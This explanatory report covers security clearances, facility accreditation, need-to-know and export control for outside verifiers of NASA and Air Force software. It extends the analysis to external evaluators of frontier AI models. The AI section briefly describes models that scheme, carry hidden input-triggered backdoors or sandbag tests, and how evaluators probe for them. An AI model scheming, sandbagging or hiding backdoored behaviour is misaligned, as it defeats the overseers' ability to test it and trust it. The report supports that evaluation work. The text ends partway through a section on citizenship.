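# Security clearances and accredited facilities for outside verifiers of proprietary systems

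## What clearance, accreditation and need-to-know mean for an outside verifier

An outside verifier is a person or body that examines a system without working for the company that developed it. Space agencies and defense ministries use such verifiers for software whose failure could kill people or lose a spacecraft. To judge the software, the verifier has to read the source code, the design documents and the records of known faults, which are usually what the owner most wants to keep from outsiders. The owner may be a government with military secrets or a company with competitors, and often the same program contains secrets belonging to both.

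In defense and space programs, officials handle the problem by investigating the people, approving their employer, certifying the room where they work and limiting what each of them may read. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a similar problem, because outside evaluators want to examine models whose loss would be very damaging.

The most formal kind of outside checking is independent verification and validation (IV&V), in which a team independent of the developer checks its software. In verification, the team checks whether the output of each development phase meets the requirements set for it. In validation, it checks whether the product is right for the mission and the customer. NASA's *IV&V Overview* follows the IEEE, an engineering standards body, in describing three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the verifiers apply their own expertise to the developer's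 products and processes. Managerial independence means that a separate organization runs the effort and chooses which parts of the software to examine, by what methods and on what schedule. Financial independence means that the developer does not hold the budget. These conditions do not concern secrecy, so a team can meet all three and still have no right to open classified files.

### Four decisions that people run together

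An outside verifier's access in the United States depends on four separate decisions, about a person, a company, a room and a piece of information.

A personnel clearance is a government finding that a person may be given classified information up to a stated level. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and officials choose among them by whether they would expect disclosure to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. *Acronyms and Definitions*, part of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a clearance as a determination that someone is "eligible" for access, which does not by itself give that person access to any file.

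A facility clearance, despite its name, is a finding that a company, rather than a building, may hold classified contracts up to a given level. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, neither a contractor nor its employees may see classified information until the responsible agency has made this finding. An engineer at an uncleared start-up therefore cannot see classified information there, even after passing a background investigation. The agency must separately approve a cleared company's ability to safeguard classified documents before the company can keep them on its premises. Without that approval, its employees must read them at a government site or in another contractor's building.

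Accreditation is the formal approval that a room or building meets a security standard. The best-known example is the sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, a US room accredited for certain intelligence material. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets the policy. ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) allows people to process, store, use or discuss this material only inside an accredited SCIF, so even fully cleared colleagues may not discuss it in an ordinary corridor. The head of an intelligence agency, or an official acting for the head, grants the accreditation.

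Need-to-know is the rule that a cleared person sees only what the assigned task requires. An authorized holder of the information must determine that the recipient needs it for work essential to a classified contract or program. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets the general rules for classified information, requires every recipient to have a need-to-know, a favorable finding of eligibility and a signed nondisclosure agreement. A clearance lasts for years and covers a whole level of secrecy, while need-to-know applies only to particular information for a particular task and can end as soon as the person's assignment changes.

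Suppose an engineer works for a contractor that checks the software of a reconnaissance satellite. She has a Top Secret clearance and approval for the relevant intelligence material, her employer has a facility clearance at the same level, and she works in an accredited SCIF. Her assignment is to check the code that keeps the satellite pointed in the right direction. While tracing a timing fault, she begins to suspect the image-processing code, which is on a server in the same room, and asks to read it. The officer responsible for that code refuses, having decided that she doesn't need it to check the pointing software. Without a need-to-know, she can't read the code, even though she and her employer are cleared and the room is accredited.

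The refusal is proper under the rules, but it may be bad for the satellite. Verifiers often can't know what they need to see until they start looking. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), the procedure its verifiers follow, directs them to examine software in its interactions with the surrounding system and warns that they cannot evaluate requirements in isolation. Managerial independence is supposed to let the verifier choose what to examine, but need-to-know gives much of that choice to the holder of the information, who may well be the party under examination. Some conflict between the two is unavoidable, and to get useful verification, a program has to settle the scope of access before the work begins.

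### Classified information and proprietary information

All four decisions concern government secrets. The owner of a proprietary system keeps its workings secret for commercial reasons, and the law treats that kind of secrecy quite differently.

Under the 2009 order, an official can classify information only if the official has the authority to do so, the information falls into one of the listed subject categories, and the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The information must also be owned or controlled by the US government, or produced by or for it. This last condition matters most for private technology. A company's secret manufacturing process can fail it even if the process is worth billions and is of great interest to foreign spies.

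Controlled unclassified information, a middle category for sensitive material that the government restricts without classifying, does not help here either. The eCFR's definition excludes information that a private body keeps in its own systems, unless it came from the government or arose from work on the government's behalf.

Companies protect their secrets mainly by contract, with trade-secret law in the background. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual instruments for AI evaluations: nondisclosure agreements, engagement letters (which set the terms for hiring an outside firm) and agreed rules of engagement for the tests. Someone who breaks a nondisclosure agreement can expect a lawsuit, whereas leaking classified information can also lead to criminal sanctions.

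NASA keeps the two kinds of secrecy apart in its planning. Each IV&V project must describe the verifiers' access rights to "proprietary and classified information" and how those rights will be secured and documented. It must also identify any clearances it needs as early as possible, because they take time. A contractor's duty to hand over its code comes from the customer, not from the verifier's clearance. NASA policy requires projects to ensure that software providers allow the access IV&V needs. Under NASA's *SWE-042*, a software engineering requirement, the project manager must have developers give the agency electronic access to the source code in a form that it can modify. NASA also tells projects to write the method of access into the contract's statement of work, with controls on both sides to protect proprietary information, so a developer that wants the contract has to accept these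 terms.

Commercial secrecy can delay a verifier even when no military secrets are involved. In its Commercial Crew Program, NASA bought rides to the International Space Station from competing companies, and one small team helped to assess the software of all of them. Cuyno, Malnick and Schaeffer (2015) give an insider account in *Software Assurance Challenges for the Commercial Crew Program*. The program limited each company's data to named points of contact. The team was too small to separate its members completely, struggled at first to get access for everyone, and had to resort to naming one contact per company. It kept separate analysis files for each company and took great care in teleconferences and review boards, where a remark about one spacecraft could reveal something to the builder of another. A background investigation provides little information about this risk of disclosure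 to competitors.

### AI evaluators and what they ask to see

AI evaluators are outside verifiers who examine AI models. METR, for example, measures models' ability to carry out substantial general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity. Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper written for the British defense institute RUSI with Google's support, describes what these evaluators ask for as "some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the tech/AI sector". According to the paper, developers restrict access because they fear losing this intellectual property,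 which leaves evaluators without the information they need to do their job well.

The most sensitive item is usually the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and where the developer can't monitor its use. Unlike stolen flight software, which is of limited use without a spacecraft, stolen weights require only suitable computers. The risk applies mainly to closed models, which outsiders can reach only through an interface the developer controls, because anyone can already download the weights of open models.

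How much an evaluator could take, or let slip, depends heavily on the depth of access. The field distinguishes three levels.

With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts to a model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. This is enough for a basic test of dangerous capabilities, in which the developer supplies a version of the model without its trained refusals and the evaluator checks how well it performs on, say, tasks from a cyberattack. But Charnock and colleagues point out that no sample of prompts can efficiently cover everything a user might type. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers.

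Grey-box access lets an evaluator see some of the model's internals. The evaluator may get the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, or may be allowed to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data). A typical evaluation at this level fine-tunes the model on harmful examples to see whether it regains a dangerous ability that safety training had only suppressed. This gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model could do if misused. Grey-box access also exposes more about the model, since a skilled evaluator may be able to work out details of its size and architecture from the word probabilities alone.

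White-box access means full access to weights and documentation. It lets an evaluator train a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The developer does not necessarily have to give the evaluator a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can offer many white-box methods through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, or can have the evaluators work on site. Writing in January 2026, they found that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

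Security clearances alone would not settle whether outside evaluators can have access to a model, because most model weights are not classified, however dangerous their theft would be. When a company trains a model with its own money, on its own or rented machines, the weights are normally not produced by or for the government or under its control, so they do not meet the ownership condition in the Obama administration's order. A model built under a government contract could be different. Some of what a private model produces could also be classified, because "Restricted Data", a category of government secret with no ownership condition, includes all data concerning the design of atomic weapons. An evaluator who tests whether a model can help design an atomic bomb might therefore encounter classified material even though the weights are unclassified.

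A clearance does not entitle its holder to see ordinary model weights or oblige the developer to show them. An evaluator may also be unable to get one. Under the eCFR's rules, a company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need access to classified information for a legitimate government purpose. An evaluator that only wants to examine a private company's unclassified model has no such need. If developers accepted only cleared evaluators, they would be choosing among firms and people cleared for some other reason.

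Developers could adapt the method that defense and space programs use. By private agreement or under a new law, they could check backgrounds, approve evaluation firms, provide secure rooms and restrict each evaluator to what the test requires. Embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access like an employee's, already depend on similar arrangements. Charnock and colleagues list personnel screening, escorts and on-site reading rooms among the safeguards that other industries use routinely, and they think such measures can probably contain the risks of deeper access. Their argument rests on an analogy that could fail. Vetting might do little to prevent the most likely kinds of weight leaks. Even if it worked well, it might not be worthwhile if the people best able to test these models are foreign nationals, academics or employees of tiny nonprofits who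 would wait a year for approval or never get it. Judging whether to vet evaluators therefore requires estimating both how much security it would add and how many capable evaluators it would exclude.

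## Which checks space and defense programs require of their software verifiers

A program office that hires an outside verifier must first decide which checks the job needs. The answer depends on what the verifier will read and touch, and for much spacecraft software it does not include a clearance. The usual checks, roughly from shallowest to deepest, are these:

| Check | What triggers it | What a pass allows |
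|---|---|---|
| Identity and suitability check | Regular access to a government building or network | Entry and an ordinary computer account |
| Public-trust investigation | Duties in which a careless or dishonest person could do serious harm, even without classified material | Sensitive but unclassified work |
| Export-control status | Technical data or source code on a US control list | Reading that material without an export license |
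| Clearance | Classified information | Access up to a stated level, subject to need-to-know |
| Special program access | A program with tighter rules than its classification level normally carries | Access to that program alone |

The first check confirms a person's identity and screens their records for anything that makes them unfit to work on a government site or network. NASA requires an identity card, the PIV credential, for anyone who needs routine access to its sites or computers for more than 179 days in a year. It issues the card to foreign nationals as well as US citizens.

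A public-trust investigation is broader and often includes the person's finances. Employers tend to call the result a "public trust clearance", which is a misnomer because passing doesn't allow someone to read even Confidential documents. SAIC, a large government contractor, used the phrase when it advertised for an intern at NASA's IV&V Program. The intern's tasks included updating the program's policies on classified information, which may not require a clearance because such policies aren't necessarily classified.

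Unlike the other checks, export-control status depends on citizenship and immigration status rather than character. A foreign engineer can pass the first two checks and still have no right to read the source code.

### Export control

Under two sets of US regulations, showing someone a document can count as exporting it. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, launch vehicles, many military spacecraft and related technical data. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover technology with both civil and military uses, including most commercial satellites.

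Under either set of rules, a company that lets a foreign person in the United States read controlled technical data or source code has made an export, known as a deemed export. This is true even if the file never leaves the server, so sharing a screen in a video call is enough. A "foreign person" here is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a person with refugee or asylum status.

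Whether the company needs a license depends on the material and on the reader's nationality. Under the EAR, officials look at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so the company may need a license to show code to a Chinese verifier but not to a Canadian one. Under the ITAR, they count every country whose citizenship the person holds or has ever held. The EAR also distinguish source code, which people write and read, from object code, the compiled version that a machine runs. Giving a foreign person object code inside the United States is not a deemed export. The company may therefore need a license for a verifier who reads the source code but not for a tester who only runs the compiled program.

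Suppose two Indian engineers join a firm that verifies launch-vehicle software, one with a green card and the other on a work visa. Export control rules let the green card holder read the flight code immediately, but the visa holder needs the State Department's authorization, even with a clean background check. If part of the design is classified, neither engineer can ordinarily read that part, because clearances go to US citizens.

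### NASA's verifiers in Fairmont

NASA runs its IV&V Program from a facility in Fairmont, West Virginia. Contractors have long done much of the work. NASA awarded the main support contract, worth up to about $170 million over five years from May 2022, to Millennium Engineering and Integration. In the summer of 2026 the agency moved part of this work to government employees. According to NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026), the program hired 51 civil servants, and 49 people took the oath on August 10. One of them, Fletcher Newell, had worked there as a contractor since early 2025, looking for defects and vulnerabilities in spacecraft including the Orion capsule and the planned Gateway lunar station.

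When verifiers move from contractor jobs to the civil service, their classified work no longer requires a facility clearance, because there is no company to approve. But the civil service hires only US citizens, with narrow exceptions, so a foreign engineer who could have worked for a contractor in Fairmont generally cannot make the same move.

Vetting of a contractor's employee starts with a description of the job. NASA's position-risk form has boxes for high, moderate and low risk, and the duties it lists include software development and IT risk analysis. It also has questions about foreign nationality and any current or past clearance. In an identity-verification attachment to one of its contracts, NASA (2015) required the employer to state the risk level of each worker's position and, if the worker had already passed a background investigation, its type, its date and the agency that completed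 it. The employer also had to acknowledge that a worker could lose access to NASA's information and systems after an unsatisfactory investigation.

New staff who need electronic access then fill in a federal background questionnaire (e-QIP), show identity documents, enroll for the card and take a course in IT security. NASA's *For IV&V Employees* lists these steps and mentions no clearance.

That omission is one of the better public clues to how much of the work is classified. Another is in NASA's *Contract Management* (2023), the program's procedure for managing its contracts, which requires the responsible official to keep the contract's DD Form 254 up to date "if the contract has one". The government uses this form to state what classified information a contract involves and how the contractor must protect it. A contract without the form gives its staff no access to classified information.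 The spacecraft in Newell's record also suggest that some of the work is unclassified, since they belong to NASA's civil exploration program.

Some of the work does need clearances. The same official helps to process them for contractors, and the program has a Special Security Officer. In 2023, NASA replaced "SCIF Custodian" with the Special Security Officer in the procedure, noting that the custodian role no longer existed in Fairmont. This suggests a change of staffing more than an end to classified work. The program also has a written procedure on clearances, but NASA's *IV&V IMS System Level Procedures and Work Instructions* lists it only as a document for internal use. Cambridge International Systems, a contractor, has advertised a Fairmont job in information security for NASA customers that required a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, though the job may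 not belong to the IV&V Program.

On this evidence, most of the program's verifiers probably need a background check and an identity card, and a minority need clearances. NASA's public procedures give no figure for either group, so the number who need clearances is a guess.

NASA also does not list the projects that need cleared verifiers, but a related contract suggests what can trigger the requirement. Around 2008, NASA drafted a contract for flight dynamics support, which includes working out spacecraft orbits, at its Goddard Space Flight Center. In the draft's DD Form 254, NASA cited a security classification guide for the Space Network, its system of relay satellites, and warned that "some personnel" might need access up to Top Secret. A civil mission can thus involve classified information through a system it relies on, even if the mission's own purpose is not secret.

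Foreign nationals can work with the program, but they have waited longer to start. NASA's *In-Processing Procedure* (2008) required employers to finish the paperwork for an ordinary newcomer at least ten business days before arrival, but processing could take up to ninety calendar days for foreign nationals and resident aliens. The longer wait therefore applied to green-card holders, even though export-control law treats them like citizens. The 2019 text of NASA's *Foreign national employee investigative requirements*, a rule for organizations that work with the agency under cooperative agreements, requires the employer to submit a name-check request and a fingerprint card at least 75 days before a foreign national starts work at a NASA site.

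In 2014, a panel of the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises government agencies on management, issued 27 findings and recommendations on how NASA handles foreign nationals' access. NASA brought the academy back in 2016, under a mandate from Congress, to review the agency's progress.

A verifier employed by one contractor often has to read another contractor's code, which requires commercial terms as well as vetting. In 2003, federal acquisition rules required the two companies to sign an agreement limiting how the verifier's employer could use the information, and the government's contracting officer had to collect a copy. In a rule proposed that year, *Contractor Access to Confidential Information*, NASA said its contracts had rarely needed such access, and it doubted that separate agreements between companies would remain workable as the need grew. NASA now has its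 own acquisition provisions on contractors' access to sensitive information. These commercial terms may matter more than the background investigation for a verifier in Fairmont who never sees classified material.

### Nuclear weapon software

The US Air Force has much stricter rules for the software of nuclear weapon systems. Its most demanding examination is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), in which outside analysts try to establish that a program cannot contribute to a nuclear safety violation. A military definition reproduced by eMilSpec lists both NSCCA and IV&V as ways to evaluate nuclear-critical software and describes both as technically, managerially and financially independent.

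The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended August 2022) sets the current rules. The nuclear weapons safety branch of the Air Force Safety Center decides which software needs a nuclear safety cross-check analysis (NSCCA). The main candidates are components that can initiate, alter or validate a "critical signal", such as a command to arm, launch or release a weapon, and components that share memory with them. Software that only passes such a signal along usually gets a lighter evaluation, in which verifiers assume that any faults are accidental. In an NSCCA, the analysts also look for deliberate sabotage and must protect their own work from it.

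The department defines independence by criteria that an auditor could check against employment records. The developer and the analysts may not belong to the same company or government organization. If both are in government, their chains of command may meet only at the head of a major command or an agency. The program office chooses the analysts' organization, but the safety branch must approve it. After leaving the team, an analyst may not join the developer's side of the same program for three years or the length of the latest software release cycle, whichever is longer, but may work for the same contractor on something else.

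Every analyst signs a nondisclosure agreement covering the analysts' requirements, procedures and methods, whereas such agreements in commercial evaluations mostly protect the developer's secrets. The developer is not allowed to see the test plans, because someone who knew the tests could write malicious code to get past them. For the same reason, fault reports should not reveal which procedure found the fault. Reports of apparent sabotage go directly to the safety branch.

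To protect the software, analysts must keep source code, tools and test procedures in a secure system that records every change so that nobody can later deny making it. They assemble their own tools, from the original suppliers where possible. They may share a laboratory with the developer only with a justification and government-approved oversight, and the two may never use it at the same time. Finally, they should rebuild the program from source and compare it bit for bit with the version the developer delivered. Without this comparison, a developer could submit clean code for examination and install something else.

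The program office must also give the analysts all the data they need to reach a verdict. They have to work from the source code, because the department does not accept documentation as the sole basis for an evaluation. When examining new software, they may ask to see neighboring software if they see a possible effect on safety. When examining a change to software that the safety branch has already certified, they must analyze every component that interfaces with it. The engineer in the reconnaissance-satellite example could have cited one of these rules when she was unable to get the image-processing code she suspected.

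The manual's chapters on verification set no clearance level for the analysts. That level depends on how the government has classified the particular weapon's data, and the contract's DD Form 254 states it. The manual's detailed rules address problems that a clearance doesn't solve, such as an analyst with a Top Secret clearance telling a former colleague at the developer what the tests look for.

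### Clearance terms in contracts

Agencies state clearance requirements in the solicitation, the document that invites bids, or in a draft of it. The wording largely determines who can compete. Even civil space work can require a Top Secret clearance. The 2024 draft for NASA's *Evaluations, Assessments, Studies, Services, and Support (EASSS) 4*, a contract to support the agency's Science Office for Mission Assessments, among others, requires the contractor to have a Top Secret facility clearance. NASA planned to issue the final request in December 2024 and award the contract in July 2025, which would have left a newcomer about seven months to find a sponsor and obtain the clearance.

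A US Navy task order, available from the data firm Boardroom Alpha, sets more exact terms. At the time of award, the contractor must have a Top Secret clearance and "a level of safeguarding of Secret". Its staff may therefore work with Top Secret documents, but only away from the company's premises. Nobody at the company may see classified information until the government has attached the final DD Form 254 to the order. These clauses are not specific to one kind of work, and a firm that wants to verify missile or military satellite software should look for the same points before it bids.

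The date by which a firm must hold a facility clearance matters as much as the clearance's level. A newcomer needs a sponsor to get one, so requiring the clearance on the day of award favors firms that already hold it. An agency can reduce this advantage by sponsoring the winner. When NASA sought a guard force for its headquarters in 2016, it agreed to sponsor the winning company for a Top Secret facility clearance, so an uncleared firm could bid with some prospect of doing the job.

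NASA appears to know that security requirements can keep small companies out of verification. In May 2026, it asked industry to comment on a planned contract for independent verification and validation (IV&V) and related engineering services. It invited comments on barriers that might limit small businesses, including "security needs" (NASA, 2026).

### How a wrong choice shows itself

If a program requires too little vetting, its verifiers cannot read what they are supposed to check. *Accident Investigations/Security Clearance Transfers* (2003), an entry in NASA's collection of lessons learned, reports the same problem in an accident investigation, which lost efficiency because some of the staff lacked the necessary clearances.

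Missing access can be harder to notice in software verification than in an investigation where someone is kept out of a room. Verifiers who cannot open part of the code can still examine the rest of it and the design documents, and their report may look complete. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the components assigned to the team with the files its members opened. Under the Air Force's rules, an evaluation of nuclear weapon software based only on documents would fail.

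A choice that was right at the start of a contract can also go out of date. NASA's IV&V officials used to review the DD Form 254 once a year, so a team could have received a classified task in March and waited until autumn for someone to notice that the contract did not provide for it. In 2018, NASA told the officials to review the form as necessary, because a new task order or a change in scope may not coincide with the annual date.

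An export-control mistake can be worse, since the program may discover it only after breaking the law. Access controls don't necessarily stop a verifier without the right license from seeing controlled code, and showing it to them on a screen during a meeting is already an export. The program has to settle each person's status before the first technical discussion, including that of people who only dial in.

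Requiring too much vetting causes less embarrassment than requiring too little, so it tends to last longer. Suppose twenty people verify the software of a weather satellite, and the only classified part is an annex on how the satellite authenticates commands from the ground. Only two of them need the annex, but the program office requires clearances for all twenty because a single rule is easier to write. The other eighteen then wait months for clearances they don't need, and the foreign nationals have to leave the team. NASA required every member of its headquarters guard force, whatever the post, to have at least a Secret clearance. That is reasonable for guards, who may be sent anywhere in a building that holds classified material. But verifiers work on assigned components, so a program can give the classified ones to particular people.

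NASA's draft contract for flight dynamics support had a better model for such a team. It required the contractor to have "a sufficient number of cleared employees" to complete the classified assignments, but did not require clearances for the rest of the staff. It is hard to decide what number is sufficient. If only two of the twenty can read the annex, the work stops when both are unavailable, and nobody else on the team can check their reasoning about it. Clearing four or five would be a sensible precaution. Since the others would not need clearances, the team's best specialist in timing faults could stay on even if she held a foreign passport, provided she had any export license she needed.

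## Clearing the verifier's company and its people

A contractor needs a facility clearance before it can put even two cleared verifiers on a job. The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*, 32 CFR Part 117, requires the company to be organized under US law, be located in the United States, have a record of honest dealing and employ enough cleared people to run a security program. A London evaluator would therefore need an American subsidiary, and the British parent would count as a foreign influence on it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) decides on facility clearances for defense contractors and, by agreement, for contractors of NASA and many other civil agencies.

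### Finding a sponsor

A company cannot apply for a clearance itself, so the process begins when a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor sponsors it. The reasoning is similar to that behind need-to-know. If companies could collect clearances in advance, more people would qualify for secrets their work didn't require, and DCSA would have more people to investigate and more companies to inspect.

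The sponsor can put forward a bidder during a competition if the bidder has to read classified material in order to bid, or it can put forward the winner after the award. DCSA's *Roadmap to Getting a Facility Clearance* (2020), a briefing for small businesses, lists what the sponsor supplies in each case. Before an award, this is the solicitation's number, dates and classification level, with a copy of the DD Form 254. After an award, it is the DD Form 254, the statement of work and the contracting agency's written authorization.

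A company usually proves that it needs access with a DD Form 254. Agencies may issue the form with the solicitation, but contractors told MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, that agencies rarely issue it before the award. A newcomer then can't prove that it needs a clearance until it wins a classified contract, and an agency has little reason to choose a bidder that may take a year to start. In MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), six interviewees also described contracting offices as unwilling or unprepared to sponsor anyone. They said some officials were too busy, some had never learned how, and some preferred to leave it to a large contractor.

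MITRE counts 6,734 participants in its study, but nearly all of them are companies represented by a trade association or a security firm. The researchers heard directly from 105 organizations, most of which would benefit from lighter rules. Their complaints about paperwork are still credible, because DCSA's own figures support them. The agency reported in *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023) that it rejected 53% of sponsorship packages, which went through 1.93 rounds on average. At the next stage, it rejected 70% of the packages for new or upgraded clearances. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, an article on a job board for cleared workers, lists the main reasons for refusing a sponsorship, including no obvious need for classified access and an incorrect DD Form 254. DCSA wanted to cut both rejection rates to about 15%, and in March 2026 it was still drafting a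 handbook meant to reduce them.

Large contractors know the process better than most contracting offices, and MITRE's interviewees considered them more efficient sponsors. Smaller companies gave up part of their margin for the help, and the arrangement could give the sponsor access to their intellectual property. The cleared contractor best placed to sponsor a verifier may also be the developer of the software being verified. A team that can lose its access when the developer ends a subcontract is not meaningfully independent, so a government sponsor is probably worth some extra delay.

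A nonprofit that tests only commercial AI models has no classified contract, so it needs another way to qualify for a clearance. An agency could give it a small classified task. The agency could also request a limited facility clearance, which under the eCFR covers one narrowly defined contract and only that agency's information. The agency must describe a compelling need and formally accept the risk. Alternatively, individual researchers can work for a company that already has a clearance, but the nonprofit itself remains uncleared. According to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee in which contractors and agencies discuss these rules, industry members objected that DCSA evaluates a university's structure as if it were a commercial company's.

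### Key managers and foreign interests

Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it considers the people who run the company. Three posts always require a clearance: the senior manager; the facility security officer, who runs the security program day to day; and the insider-threat official, who looks for employees misusing their access. The two security officials must be US citizens and employees. The eCFR's rules on these managers let one person hold both security posts, and a very small firm would almost certainly choose that. DCSA can also require clearances for other directors and executives, or let the board pass a resolution excluding them from classified information.

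A cleared employee must fill the two security posts at all times, so a small company would be wise to train a deputy. If the chief executive leaves, however, the board can temporarily exclude an uncleared successor.

Next, DCSA examines foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI when a foreign person, firm or government has the power, whether or not it is used, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The company declares its foreign ties on Standard Form 328, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests. The questions cover foreign shareholders, directors who are not US citizens, foreign debts and foreign income, among other things. A company that answers "yes" has to give details, but the answer doesn't disqualify it. At the NISPPAC meeting in March 2026, an industry member said that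 the current form's question about agreements with foreign persons was so broad that companies spent months collecting irrelevant contracts. An evaluator that tests models for British or Canadian developers might have to report each of those engagements.

If DCSA finds FOCI, the company normally has to offset it before it can get a clearance. The measure depends on how much power the foreign interest has:

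| Position of the foreign interest | Usual measure | What changes at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but has no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board acknowledges the holding and bars the holder from classified information |
| Has a right to a board seat but not control | Security control agreement | At least one outside director joins the board, and DCSA approves plans for visits and electronic communications with the foreign side |
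| Controls the company and keeps a say in running it | Special security agreement | Outside directors outnumber the owner's representatives, and access to Top Secret and some other material may need a further government finding |
| Controls the company but gives up running it | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens whom the government approves vote the owner's shares, and the company can compete for work at any level |

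Outside directors are cleared US citizens with no previous ties to the company or the foreign owner. They sit with the company's cleared managers on a security committee that answers to the government. A firm with thousands of employees can afford this, but a firm of twelve may pay more for its board than for its security officer. From October 2020, Congress removed the requirement for the further finding for companies that operate under a special security agreement and have owners in certain allied countries.

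FOCI is also slow to resolve. MITRE found that review and mitigation commonly take 40 weeks or more, and that final approval of some agreements takes years. DCSA (2026) aims to finish vetting 90% of facility clearance and FOCI cases within 14 days of receiving the package, and to have any mitigation in place within 45 days on average. The plan depends on a computer system that the agency expects to be fully working by the end of September 2027, so a company that applies now should not plan around those targets.

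Britain runs a similar scheme. A company that will keep material marked Secret or above on its own premises needs a Facility Security Clearance, the successor to List X. It also needs a sponsor, normally the contracting authority or a contractor higher in the supply chain. A Security Aspects Letter lists the classified parts of the contract, much as the DD Form 254 does.

### Investigating the people

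The employer decides which of its people need a clearance and asks DCSA to investigate them. First-time applicants still fill in Standard Form 86 through an online system called eApp, the successor to e-QIP. The form is long and covers ten years of addresses and jobs, foreign relatives and travel, debts, drug use, arrests and much else. A simpler form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, is being introduced. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, counted only a little over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026. DCSA started with people who were updating their details after five years, and the council expects all applicants to use the form by September 2027.

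The depth of the investigation depends on its tier. Tiers 1, 2 and 4 are for low-, moderate- and high-risk jobs without classified access. Tier 3 supports a Confidential or Secret clearance and consists mostly of record checks. For Tier 5, which supports a Top Secret clearance and access to compartmented intelligence, investigators also interview the applicant, colleagues and neighbors. The government is merging the five tiers into three, with Secret in the moderate tier and Top Secret in the high one. In April 2026, the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the others are due to follow by the end of September 2027.

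Adjudication, the decision itself, follows Security Executive Agent Directive 4, in force since 2017. It has 13 guidelines:

- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence
- foreign preference
- sexual behavior
- personal conduct
- financial considerations
- alcohol consumption
- drug involvement and substance misuse
- psychological conditions
- criminal conduct
- handling protected information
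- outside activities
- use of information technology

Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. The adjudicator then judges the "whole person," considering how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time, whether they acted voluntarily, whether they have changed, and how easily someone could use the conduct to pressure them. If doubt remains, the adjudicator must decide in favor of national security.

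Some of these guidelines affect AI evaluators more than the average defense employee. Having parents in China raises a question about foreign influence, and paid work for a foreign institute can raise one about outside activities. Cannabis use counts against an applicant even where state law permits it. An applicant who broke into a university server at 17 has a problem under the guideline on information technology, but ten years of honest work as a penetration tester would count strongly in the applicant's favor. Omitting the break-in from the form would probably do more damage than the break-in itself, because dishonesty falls under the guideline on personal conduct.

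After a first look at the questionnaire, fingerprints and some records, DCSA considers most contractor applicants for an interim clearance, which lets them start before the final decision. An interim Secret clearance gives access to most Secret material but not, for example, to nuclear weapon data or codes for secure communications. DCSA can withdraw an interim clearance at any time, and the applicant cannot appeal.

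To refuse a final clearance, however, DCSA must send the contractor's employee a statement of reasons, which the employee can answer in writing or contest at a hearing before an administrative judge. The losing side can take the judge's decision to an appeal board. The judges and the board belong to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, a legal body outside DCSA, whose lawyers also check the statements before they go out. Its director told NISPPAC in March 2026 that over a year they had reviewed 1,024 statements and rejected 90, or nearly 9%, as factually or legally wrong.

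Under reciprocity, a cleared person who moves to another agency should not need a second investigation. Within the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, such a transfer takes about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council has no reliable figure for the rest of the government. An agency may also ask for something the first one didn't require, such as a polygraph. Reciprocity also applies to companies, but they can fail to use it. One company told MITRE that it went through the whole process again for a military department because nobody explained that a "facility clearance" was the approval it already had from an intelligence agency.

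A cleared person can see compartmented intelligence only after an agency nominates them and briefs them into the program. A defense official told NISPPAC that an Air Force pilot project cut the time this takes by 60–80% and recovered about $100 million a year in billable work.

After the decision, cleared people undergo continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records produce alerts and officials follow up the ones that matter. This has replaced the reinvestigation they used to undergo every few years, which DCSA stopped offering at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. An open alert can prevent someone from moving to a new contract or special access program even while they continue in their old job, as industry members complained at NISPPAC's September meeting. ExecutiveGov reported that the Department of Homeland Security took an average of 13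 days to review each alert, but DCSA gave contractors no comparable figure.

### Citizenship, and the British alternative

Only US citizens, including naturalized ones, can hold a US clearance. A second passport doesn't automatically disqualify a citizen. Green-card holders are ineligible, however long they have lived in the country.

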